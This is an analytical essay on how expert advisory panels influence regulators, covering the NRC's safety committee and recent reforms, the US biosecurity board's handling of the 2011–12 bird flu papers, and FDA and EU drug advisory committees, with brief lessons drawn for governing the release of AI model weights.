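Binding authority did not protect the boards from the people who controlled their budget. In June 2010 a board refused to let the Department of Energy withdraw its application for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The commissioners split two to two over whether to reverse the board, so its ruling stood. But in the same September 2011 order, they told the board to wrap up its work because the money was running out. The review stopped until a federal court ordered the NRC to resume it in 2013.

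The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes an NRC rule, published on 3 November, that sets deadlines for the boards' initial decisions and shortens appeals to the commissioners. The rule sorts contested cases into three tracks, and the most complex usually follow an 18-month schedule. It applies to cases that the NRC announces on or after 3 December. The House has also passed a bill that would drop the hearing on certain applications if no affected party asks for one.

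### Down to the statutory minimum

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It accuses the NRC of being too cautious about remote risks and orders it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Section 4(b) tells the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to "the minimum necessary" under the statute and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

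The president could do this alone because much of the committee's work was based only on regulation or habit. He couldn't abolish the reviews that section 182b requires. The committee soon adjusted. In July 2026 it reviewed a proposed rewrite of the licensing rules, and in its letter to the NRC it supported the proposal "at a high level", offered detailed comments and concentrated on what was new.

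The NRC wrote the cut into its regulations on 17 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule:

- ends the automatic referral of licence renewals to the committee, and drops the provision for sending it licence amendments;
- ends its review, every three years, of the NRC's safety research;
- removes its power to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days;
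- excludes subjects that the NRC calls unrelated or tangential to a plant's safety, such as physical security and emergency response outside the site.

The commissioners can still ask for a particular review. The rule also sets a minimum of seven members, while the statute sets none; the committee has had nine over the past year. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The NRC chose this fast procedure because it considers the change uncontroversial, although four months earlier the committee's future had caused the sharpest split at a House meeting on six nuclear bills.

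The exclusion of emergency response is odd, because Emche and colleagues, who favour a narrower committee, cite the committee's review of smaller emergency planning zones for advanced reactors as an example of its best work. The question was new, and the committee's support helped the staff defend their answer.

### The House bill

The executive order cuts the committee to the minimum in the statute, and Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced a bill in July 2026 to lower that minimum. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026) would have the committee review an application only "if the Commission specifically requests" it. The same condition would apply to its advice on reactor hazards and safety standards. The committee could propose a review but could not begin one without the commissioners' agreement.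 The commissioners would also choose the chair, whom the members now elect, and new members could normally serve no more than two terms.

Any report on an application would still be public. But the commissioners could license the first reactor of a new type without consulting the committee, which the executive order does not allow.

Keith (2026), in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, reported on 12 November that the House had passed the bill that week, and in mid-November it was awaiting Senate action. The text may have been softened along the way, since Harshbarger had promised to work with members who objected. 24-ore's *Dhoma e Përfaqësuesve miraton me shumicë dërrmuese dy projektligje bërthamore*, an Albanian news report, says that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved all six bills unanimously on 2 September, which would be surprising if nobody had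 compromised with the objectors.

### Is the second review worth having?

Emche and colleagues make the fullest case for narrowing the committee's role, based on interviews with more than 35 people, including former commissioners and current and former committee members. In 1957 almost every reactor was a new design and the AEC's staff had little experience. The United States has since licensed over a hundred familiar water-cooled reactors, and some of the staff know these designs as well as the committee does. Yet the committee must still review every copy of a design, and a full calendar could delay the new designs that most need review. Some interviewees complained that members used meetings to pursue their personal curiosity. Applicants are also billed for the time staff spend preparing for the committee's reviews.

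The report comes from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants to speed up advanced reactors, and one of its authors, the former commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield, is a lawyer in the licensing business. But the report isn't hostile to the safeguards committee. Merrifield told a House hearing that commissioners struggling with a technical issue had found the safeguards committee's second opinion very valuable, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*. At the same hearing, the head of the industry's trade association called the safeguards committee a needed body.

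The Office of Rep. Diana Harshbarger's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* warns that reviewing every application equally could become a "procedural bottleneck", but gives no figure for the delay. The NRC expects its own November rule, which is separate from the bill, to save about $390,000 a year, roughly the cost of one or two senior engineers. A few months' delay to a reactor could cost a company far more, but supporters of the bill would need to show that the committee causes such delays, and the public debate has included few numbers.

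Representative Kathy Castor, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, supported the bill's focus on novel issues but opposed letting the NRC decide when the committee may review an application, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez argued against a committee that "only has an ability to say something if the NRC asks them to", as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills* (2026). She cited two problems that she said the committee had found on its own: a weakness in the cooling of NuScale's small reactor and corrosion in Kairos Power's Hermes 2.

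In the NuScale case, steam from the core could condense into water without boron, the additive that restrains the chain reaction, and flow back into the core. NuScale changed the design before the staff approved it in 2020. Both reactors were new designs, so commissioners acting in good faith would probably have requested a review of each under the bill, but they could not have requested a review of the specific flaw because nobody had told them about it. The examples are therefore stronger evidence against tightly restricting what the committee may look at than against skipping reviews of routine applications.

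The claim that the committee duplicates the staff's work holds only if the agency has enough staff to do that work. Representative Robert Menendez said in July that more than 400 career staff had left since January 2025, with some of the heaviest losses in safety teams. The commissioners who would decide whether to consult the committee are also under pressure. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Trump fired one commissioner in June 2025, and quotes unnamed officials who say the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy. The White House disputes this account of the reforms. Even so, an 18-month licensing deadline gives any commissioner a reason not to request a committee report that might raise new questions.

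Dropping the automatic review of repeat designs seems reasonable, because the committee has already judged them and they have a long operating record. Letting the commissioners decide whether the committee reviews a first-of-a-kind reactor is much harder to justify. Congress could exempt repeat designs and leave the committee free to start other reviews on its own initiative, which is close to what Castor asked for.

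### Publicity needs a letter

Publicity makes it harder to override the panel only if the panel gets to write its letter. The 1957 law was a response to an agency that had tried to hide an unwelcome report. Under the 2026 bill, the agency could avoid such a report by not requesting it, and outsiders would have nothing to quote.

Fermi's opponents also had seven years between the construction permit and the reactor's first start-up, which gave them time for lawsuits, experiments and a second look by the committee. Nothing makes an AI developer wait like that, so a panel that relied on publicity would need a fixed interval between its letter and the release of a model's weights. The decision to request the letter also could not be left to the developer.

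The licensing boards are less exposed to that last problem, because an objector who meets the NRC's rules has a right to a hearing even if the commissioners don't want one. The committee's reviews depend on a list of duties that the president has already shortened and Congress may shorten further.

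## The US biosecurity board and the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In the autumn of 2011, US officials asked a panel of experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether two finished papers on bird flu should appear in full. The board advised against it. Three months later, after the authors had revised the papers, it advised in favour. This is the closest case in biology or nuclear power to a decision about publishing model weights. Unlike a reactor, which takes years to build, a paper can be published in a day, and nobody can take back its contents afterwards.

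### Advice to people who could not give orders

The US government created the board after the anthrax attacks of 2001 to advise it on "dual-use" research, legitimate work that someone could misuse to cause harm. The board had up to 25 voting members, from microbiologists to specialists in law enforcement and scientific publishing. Another 15 federal departments and agencies sent representatives who could speak but not vote. According to Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, members held security clearances, so they could hear classified evidence that most scientists cannot.

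The board had no legal authority to control publication or demand changes, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Its advice went to the director of NIH and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who decided what to pass on to the journals. These officials could not give the journals orders either, and free-speech law would have made it hard for them to gain that power. An editor could therefore publish against the board's advice even after the government had adopted it.

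In 2005 the department had asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a paper on how an attacker might contaminate the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The journal published it anyway, arguing in an editorial that open inquiry makes the public safer. That same year the board, then new, reviewed papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and recommended open publication.

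### The advice of December 2011

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, although the true death rate is disputed because mild cases go uncounted. It rarely spread between people. Two NIH-funded teams showed that an altered form of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

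The papers reached the board late and indirectly. In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired Arizona judge who served on the board, writes that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with the health department, which turned to the board. She thinks NIH should have spotted the problem when it funded the experiments, since expert reports in 2004 and 2007 had listed this kind of work as needing special scrutiny.

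After long deliberations behind closed doors, the board announced on 20 December 2011 its advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. Holtcamp reported that all 23 members agreed. A few weeks later, members wrote in *Science* that the harm of full publication exceeded its benefits (Berns, Casadevall and colleagues, 2012, *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*).

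The editors had no duty to comply, but they held the papers back. They agreed to consider redacted versions only if the government arranged to give the full results to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, and *Science* asked for a "written, transparent plan" for doing so. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers suspended this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The board's advice delayed publication by several months, but only because the editors and authors chose to wait.

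### Why restricted sharing failed

Under the December compromise, the public would learn that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and only vetted experts would get the details. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) records that when the board met again in March, officials told it they were still looking for a secure way to share those details. Someone had to vet the experts, but Kenneth Berns, a board member and geneticist at the University of Florida, told Holtcamp that "no agency was willing to take it on".

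The law made it hard to share the papers' details with only a limited group. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that, under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research are either open to everyone or classified. Officials could hardly classify work that university laboratories had done in the open. US export rules largely exempt research that scientists are free to publish, but sending withheld details to selected scientists abroad may count as an export. Sharing a paper with a few foreigners could therefore be legally harder than sharing it with everybody.

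The data would also have had many readers. Laboratories in the countries where H5N1 circulates had the strongest claim to it, and each extra reader would have made a leak more likely. Amy Patterson, an NIH official, warned that if the United States redacted the papers, the regions most at risk of an outbreak might think it was withholding vital health information.

Staged access to an AI model is easier to manage when users run it on the developer's servers. Giving the weights to selected researchers would raise the same problems as in 2012, beginning with which agency or company would select the researchers and be responsible for a leak.

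### The reversal

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, where 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The authors presented unpublished data there and then revised their manuscripts. The health department reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March to judge the new versions in a closed session that included a classified briefing.

The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after he made some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term and might improve the monitoring of flu viruses in animals and people. The board added that Fouchier's paper should not include further details that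 would help someone build a strain both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought his paper was already dangerous and that monitoring systems were too weak to make much use of it soon.

In April, Francis Collins, then the NIH director, announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) that he and the health secretary accepted the recommendation and had told the journals so. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

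### The Dutch licence

Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. Before the board's second review, the government had invoked European export-control law, which required him to get the licence before sending his manuscript to a journal in the United States. He objected that this was basic science, which the rules exempt, but he applied, and the government granted the licence in late April.

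The Dutch government could thus have stopped Fouchier from sending out the paper whatever the American board said, but its approval did not oblige *Science* to publish it. Officials rather than an expert panel held this power, and it covered only one of the two papers. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

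Ron Atlas, a biologist at the University of Louisville, told Holtcamp that mandatory controls "won't work when you're dealing with a global enterprise", since the US government can classify only American research. He was right about that limit, but the Dutch government could control a paper from Rotterdam. A mandatory system therefore needs the consent of the country where the work is done, and a binding panel on model weights would need it too.

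### Did the board correct itself or give way?

The evidence in the revised papers supports the kinder reading, that the board changed its position because the facts had changed, as a good panel should. Fouchier clarified that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, which made it look less dangerous than members had feared in December. The board also heard new findings about how the virus was evolving in nature. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credited the change to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health.

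Michael Osterholm, a member who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, disagreed. In a letter to Patterson that leaked in April, he wrote that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports his complaint that the technical experts did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka and so had a stake in the result. He said nobody involved in frontline control of the virus had spoken, and he called the security briefing one of the most useless he had heard. He alleged a wish to get the government out of a dilemma, but no sinister motive. Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News, but *Nature* also reported the letter. Ehrlich, who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said the letter made "very valid points".

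Patterson replied point by point in a letter, which CIDRAP News summarised in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that members had received the draft agenda a week in advance and that Osterholm had sent no comments. She also said that he had presented some of the views he called missing, and that a World Health Organization official had represented flu control at the meeting. She pointed out that the board was judging different manuscripts, so it had not reconsidered its December advice.

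The votes partly support Patterson. Osterholm, the strongest critic of the meeting, voted to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, so he too had changed his mind about one of the two papers. But if all the members had backed the cuts in December, twelve of them changed their minds about Fouchier's paper and six, who heard the same evidence, did not. The board later wrote that such assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments".

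Berns gave a more ordinary explanation than new evidence or a rigged meeting, saying that the members "found out they couldn't make redaction work". In December they had chosen between full publication and a cut version with a channel for giving experts the details. By March the channel did not exist, so the only alternative to full publication was to keep the details from everyone, including the people trying to detect a pandemic. A member could reasonably vote differently on that choice without thinking the papers any safer. This is probably the best explanation of the majority's vote as a group, although outsiders can't check it because the meeting was closed.

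NIH's role made suspicion hard to dispel. It had paid for the research, its staff planned the meeting, and the director of the institute that funded both teams took part in the debate as a non-voting member. Ehrlich called this an inherent conflict of interest. She proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget and could call its own meetings. A funding agency would have only a limited say in the commission about research it had paid for. She left open whether the commission's view should be binding, perhaps with an appeal to a cabinet member.

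If the board's December 2011 advice had been binding, the details could not have been published in 2012 unless somebody reopened the case. The board met again only because the health department asked it to. Anyone who would have preferred a veto in December has to explain who could have lifted it in March 2012, and on what evidence.

### From publication to funding

The US government responded by moving the decision to an earlier stage. On the first day of the March meeting, when the bird flu papers had already been written, it issued a policy that required agencies to screen the research they fund for dangerous uses, much as the board had recommended in 2007. If an agency could not make a project safe enough, it could classify the work, withdraw the funding or ask the researchers to redact their publications voluntarily.

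Stricter rules followed in 2013 for experiments that make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. A proposal had to meet seven criteria, including that such a virus could also arise naturally, and then pass a review by the health department. As Epstein describes it, NIH could not fund a proposal that failed the review, but did not have to fund one that passed. The department, rather than the board, held this one-way veto.

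After safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" work, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The board advised on what should replace the pause, and a broader version of the departmental review did so in 2017. In 2022 officials asked the board to review the rules again, and a new government-wide policy came out in 2024. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded dangerous gain-of-function work and ordered a replacement for the policy.

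The United States Government (2026) issued that replacement on 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or infect new hosts, combined with the potential for serious harm to society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and longtime critic of such work, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

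Projects that might cross the threshold go to a single "independent third-party review body", which the funding agencies were to set up within 90 days. Its members are officials and outside experts. It should normally report within 90 days of receiving a file, and it makes a "final recommendation" to the agency that wants to fund the project.

| Decision | Who decides | Effect of a negative review |
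|---|---|---|
| Publishing the two papers, 2011–12 | The journals, and for Fouchier's paper also the Dutch government | None in law |
| Funding certain H5N1 experiments, from 2013 | NIH, if the health department's review is favourable | The project gets no money |
| Funding possibly dangerous gain-of-function work, from 2026 | The funding agency, after the review body's recommendation | The policy does not state one |

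The last row shows an odd gap in a policy that can bar offenders from federal research money for up to five years. An agency may not fund work that meets the definition, and the review body checks whether a project does. But if the body concluded that a project was dangerous and the agency disagreed, the text doesn't settle whose view would prevail or require the agency to explain its decision. On paper, then, the review is compulsory but its result is advisory. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, so outsiders could at least compare them with the grants, except where officials withhold details for security or commercial reasons.

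The body is also less independent than its name suggests, because it is created by the agencies whose projects it reviews. Ehrlich's commission would have been separate from those agencies. Under the Risky Research Review Act, a bill in the current Congress, a security board within the executive branch would review funding for such projects.

The policy gives nobody a veto over a finished paper. Under it, journals "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts. Agencies can make limits on sharing results a condition of a grant, so researchers accept those limits before they start. Privately funded laboratories with no federal grants are only encouraged to follow the rules, and the government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop all such research. The ban doesn't cover purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves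 a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

In September 2026 NIH was still keeping potentially dangerous projects on hold until it had written its own requirements. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up local review committees.

The biosecurity board has no part in the new system. Neither the July policy nor NIH's current page on biosafety and biosecurity policy mentions it, and it is unclear whether the board still meets. The new body's job is to judge funding proposals. If the old board no longer meets, an editor who receives a paper like Fouchier's from a privately funded laboratory has no obvious panel of security-cleared experts to ask.

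## Drug regulators and the committees that advise them

The biosecurity board advised on too few papers to show how often officials reject an expert panel's advice. Drug regulation provides more cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug, has asked outside experts to vote on hundreds of decisions. Researchers who compared those votes with the agency's later actions found that it usually followed the panel's recommendation. But the agency also chooses whether to consult a panel, and it does so for far fewer drugs than it did in 2010.

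### How the FDA puts a question to its experts

FDA staff review every application and approve most drugs without outside advice. For an important new type of medicine, or a decision that divides the staff, they can call a meeting of one of the agency's advisory committees, each of which covers a field such as cancer drugs or vaccines. A 1972 law on federal advisory committees opens these meetings to the public, with rare exceptions.

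The FDA writes the questions for its advisory committees and appoints their members. Standing members serve fixed terms, and the agency adds temporary voting members who know the disease. Drug committees had a median of 15 members between 2017 and 2021, about half of them temporary, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. Most voters are doctors and scientists, and a few represent patients or consumers.

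Before the meeting, the company and the regulator's staff publish their interpretations of the trials. At the meeting, both present their case and members question them. Patients, critics and anyone else who has signed up can also speak. Members then vote electronically at the same time, so that nobody can copy a senior colleague's vote, and each explains their vote aloud.

Votes by the FDA's advisory committees do not bind the agency. American drug law requires the FDA to document its reasons for the decision it makes after a vote, but sets no standard for those reasons. The committees therefore have less power than the Preventive Services Task Force, another panel of outside medical experts, whose top-rated recommendations insurers must cover.

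### Two counts that seem to disagree

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared committee votes on drugs and medical devices at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's final actions. Nearly three-quarters of the meetings concerned first approvals, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory workers. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and in 75% of those cases it was stricter than its advisers.

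Disagreement between the regulator and its committee was more common when the committee had split and when the question concerned a product's safety. It was not associated with press coverage, statements by members of the public or committee members' conflicts of interest.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, read the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. They treated the majority vote as the committee's recommendation and compared it with what the agency had done a year later and by 30 November 2022. The FDA's action matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%. When the two differed over a new drug, the agency was usually less strict than its advisers, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues had found.

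Most of the contradiction comes from when the researchers stopped counting.

| First approvals of new drugs | After a vote in favour | After a vote against |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | FDA had approved 127 of 149 (85%) | FDA had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) |
| By 30 November 2022 | FDA had approved 142 of 147 (97%) | FDA had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The second row leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

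After one year, 22 drugs with a favourable committee vote were still waiting for approval and 8 with an unfavourable vote were on sale. The agency therefore looked stricter than its advisers in 73% of the disagreements, almost exactly the share reported by Zhang and colleagues, who also stopped counting after a year. By late 2022, only 5 of the drugs with a favourable vote were still unapproved, while 20 with an unfavourable vote had been approved, so the agency looked more lenient than its advisers in 80% of the disagreements.

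Neither count measures overrides very well. If the FDA takes fourteen months to approve a drug its committee favoured, it has been slow but has hardly rejected the advice. A company whose drug fails a vote may also return with a better trial. Among the drugs the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, and 700 days is long enough for a company to gather new evidence.

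Committees advised the FDA to wait for further trial results on three cancer drugs. The agency followed this advice on pembrolizumab, approving the new use after the results arrived. It overrode the advice on selinexor and olaparib by approving them before the results arrived. It also asked the manufacturer of atezolizumab to withdraw two uses of the drug that the committee had voted to keep.

Daval and colleagues also found that the FDA seldom went back to a committee that had voted against a drug, and that it held second votes on only eight new drugs in twelve years. Six of the eight had been voted down the first time. The committees supported all six in the second vote, and the FDA approved them. For most of the other drugs it approved after an unfavourable vote, the FDA never asked the experts whether the new evidence had changed their minds.

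### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

The 88% match between committee votes and FDA decisions is weaker evidence that the FDA follows its committees than it seems, because both favour most drugs. In the final count of first approvals, the committees had favoured 71% of the drugs and the FDA had approved 78%, so votes and decisions would have matched about 62% of the time even if they were unrelated. The actual figure is well above that, so something must connect them.

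Daval and colleagues suggest that when the FDA's decisions match its advisers' votes, the advisers may have predicted what the agency was going to do anyway rather than persuaded it, or the agency may have organised the meeting to get the answer it wanted. Committee members read the staff's analysis and hear the staff present it before they vote, so in some cases the agency probably influences the panel rather than the other way round.

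The agency also has some control because it words the question. On selinexor and olaparib, the FDA asked whether approval should "be delayed", so a yes vote went against the company. Daval and colleagues counted these votes correctly but warn that differences in wording may have affected how members voted. Nobody seems to know by how much.

To detect a committee's influence, researchers would need to know what the staff intended before the meeting and how often a vote changed it. The published briefing papers give some clues, but staff who call a meeting because they are undecided may have had no position to change. The median wait of 700 days after a no vote suggests some effect, though weak drugs would have waited longer even without a committee.

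### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears clumps of the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped its two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After analysing more of the data, the company reported that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other.

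FDA staff worked closely with Biogen on the application and wrote a joint briefing document with the company for the committee. One of the agency's statisticians disagreed with the document. On 6 November 2020 the committee voted on whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets it clear a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a biological marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The marker here was amyloid. The committee had not voted on accelerated approval, and a senior official had told members at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as such a marker.

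The approval was therefore an unusual override. The committee had said that the trials did not show the drug helped patients. The FDA did not claim otherwise, but approved the drug on a basis the committee had never discussed. The agency published its reasons the same day and acknowledged that its advisers had disagreed, but no rule required it to consult them again.

Three members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He was also senior author on the study by Daval and colleagues. His view may have influenced the study's comments on the FDA, but its counts come from public records.

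In July 2021 the acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate FDA staff's dealings with Biogen. In a December 2022 report, two House committees called the review "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen within a year, and found that the FDA had spent nine months considering an ordinary approval before switching to accelerated approval after about three weeks' review. In January 2025 the inspector general's office raised concerns about three of the 24 accelerated approvals it had examined, including aducanumab's.

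By then aducanumab had failed commercially. Biogen had set a price of $56,000 a year and later halved it, and some large hospitals refused to give the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments. It said that doubts about safety or effectiveness had played no part in the decision.

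Defenders of the approval can point to two later antibodies against amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, which modestly slowed decline in large trials and which the FDA's advisers backed unanimously. Those results suggest the agency's theory about amyloid was reasonable. But the committee had judged the evidence on aducanumab, and because Biogen ended the confirmatory trial early, there may never be a proper test of whether that drug works.

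The committee could not keep aducanumab off the market, but its vote gave insurers, hospitals and Congress a public record to use against the approval. That record helped only because Medicare could still refuse to pay for the drug, hospitals could refuse to prescribe it, and Biogen could stop selling it. If a company publishes a model's weights against its panel's advice, buyers can decline to use the model, but that does not remove it from other people's computers.

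### Europe's rule on reasons

In the European Union, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, a panel within the European Medicines Agency, gives an opinion on every application for an EU-wide drug licence. The European Commission then makes the decision. The opinion is formally only advisory, but under a 2004 regulation the Commission must attach a detailed explanation if it proposes to depart from the committee's opinion.

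The European Commission rarely rejects the opinions of the European Medicines Agency's human medicines committee. When it had questions about the safety of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in January 2025, it sent them to the committee instead of rejecting its favourable opinion. The committee stood by its advice, and the Commission licensed the drug in April.

The courts had already set a standard for such explanations in a case about animal feed. European farmers were giving pigs and poultry small doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to make them grow faster. In 1998 Denmark banned the practice, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which concluded in July that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify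 a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, but the committee said it added nothing new.

The Council, made up of the member states' ministers, nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as growth promoters that December. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued, arguing among other things that the Council had gone against its own scientists.

The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, ruled against Pfizer in September 2002. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains the judges' reasoning. The committee's role was to supply the analysis, and the institutions could reject its opinion if they explained why. They had to compare their own findings with the committee's and give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council met this test, in part because it relied mainly on material in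 the committee's opinion but drew a different conclusion about how much risk to accept.

Segnana thinks the court divided authority correctly between scientists and politicians. Scientists can estimate a risk, but whether society should accept it is a political question, and the judges noted that the committee's members had neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities. The argument is persuasive where the committee and the Council disagree about how much risk is acceptable. It is less persuasive where they disagree about the facts, as they partly did here, since the Council relied on a rat study that the committee had dismissed.

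The judges also said that the institutions could act without consulting the committee only in exceptional circumstances, but they interpreted this exception generously. They held that the committee's brief dismissal of the rat study did not count as a scientific opinion, then excused the lack of one because the institutions already knew enough. In a parallel case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban on a second antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although the Commission had not obtained the committee's opinion on that drug. It held that the institutions could rely on the committee's opinions about the other antibiotics and on reports by other scientific bodies.

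The court therefore checks that the decision-maker has engaged with the science, without deciding who was right. A decision-maker with competent staff can usually pass this check. But a minister who simply disliked an opinion would have to find scientists willing to support a different one in writing, which is more than American law requires of the FDA.

### Orphacol, where the Commission lost

The Commission lost a case over Orphacol, a treatment for rare liver disorders that can kill babies within months. The French company Laboratoires CTRS applied for an EU licence in October 2009. It had no clinical trials and relied on published studies and years of use in French hospitals. The medicines committee recommended approval in December 2010 and again in April 2011, agreeing that it would be unethical to leave some patients untreated for the sake of a trial.

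The European Commission refused to license the drug Orphacol in May 2012, although two committees of member-state representatives had opposed its draft refusal in the autumn of 2011. The General Court of the European Union annulled the refusal in July 2013. According to the court's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decision refusing to grant a marketing authorisation for Orphacol* (2013), the Commission had been wrong to deny that the drug was in well-established medical use and to insist on comprehensive data when so few patients existed. The Commission granted the licence that September, according to the National Law Review.

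The judges found errors in how the Commission had applied the licensing rules, and the court's summary does not mention the Pfizer standard. So the case shows that a court can reverse a decision that went against a panel, but not that a regulator will lose just because it gave poor reasons. The opinion still helped the company, because the judges relied on the panel's finding that a trial would be unethical, which the Commission had not challenged.

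The licence came almost two and a half years after the committee's second opinion. CTRS could at least win in the end, because a refusal is not permanent. Someone who wanted to overturn an approval would also have a useful remedy, because a regulator can take a drug off the market.

### When the agency stops asking

The override rate covers only the drugs that the FDA sends to a committee, so an agency that consulted its panel only when sure of the answer would have a rate of zero. Earlier research cited by Daval and colleagues found that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2010, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. Daval and colleagues themselves counted 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, while the agreement rate hardly changed.

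Committee review declined despite a 2007 law requiring the FDA to send each drug with a new active ingredient to a committee before approving it, or else explain in its letter to the company why it did not. Pink Sheet's *FDA Approving More Novel Drugs Without Advisory Committee Review* found that 13 of the 30 novel drugs approved in 2011 had not gone to a committee. Citeline's *US FDA's Breakneck Approval Pace Clashes With Advisory Committee Mandate* reported more than 100 approvals in 2018 and 2019, almost all without committee review. A sentence in the letter saying that the application raised no difficult issues is enough. The requirement places almost no burden on the agency because no court or outside body normally examines its explanation.

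A committee that has said no cannot insist on a second hearing. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's Covid vaccine for the general population. A few months later the FDA authorised it without reconvening the committee. The surgeon Marty Makary called it "a slap in the face to science" when the agency extended boosters to children aged 12 to 15, again without a meeting.

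The FDA held far fewer advisory committee meetings after Makary became commissioner in 2025. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that by September the agency had held seven since President Trump's return to office, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he would like to end votes on individual drugs, arguing that they were a lot of work for everyone and redundant now that the agency published its rejection letters.

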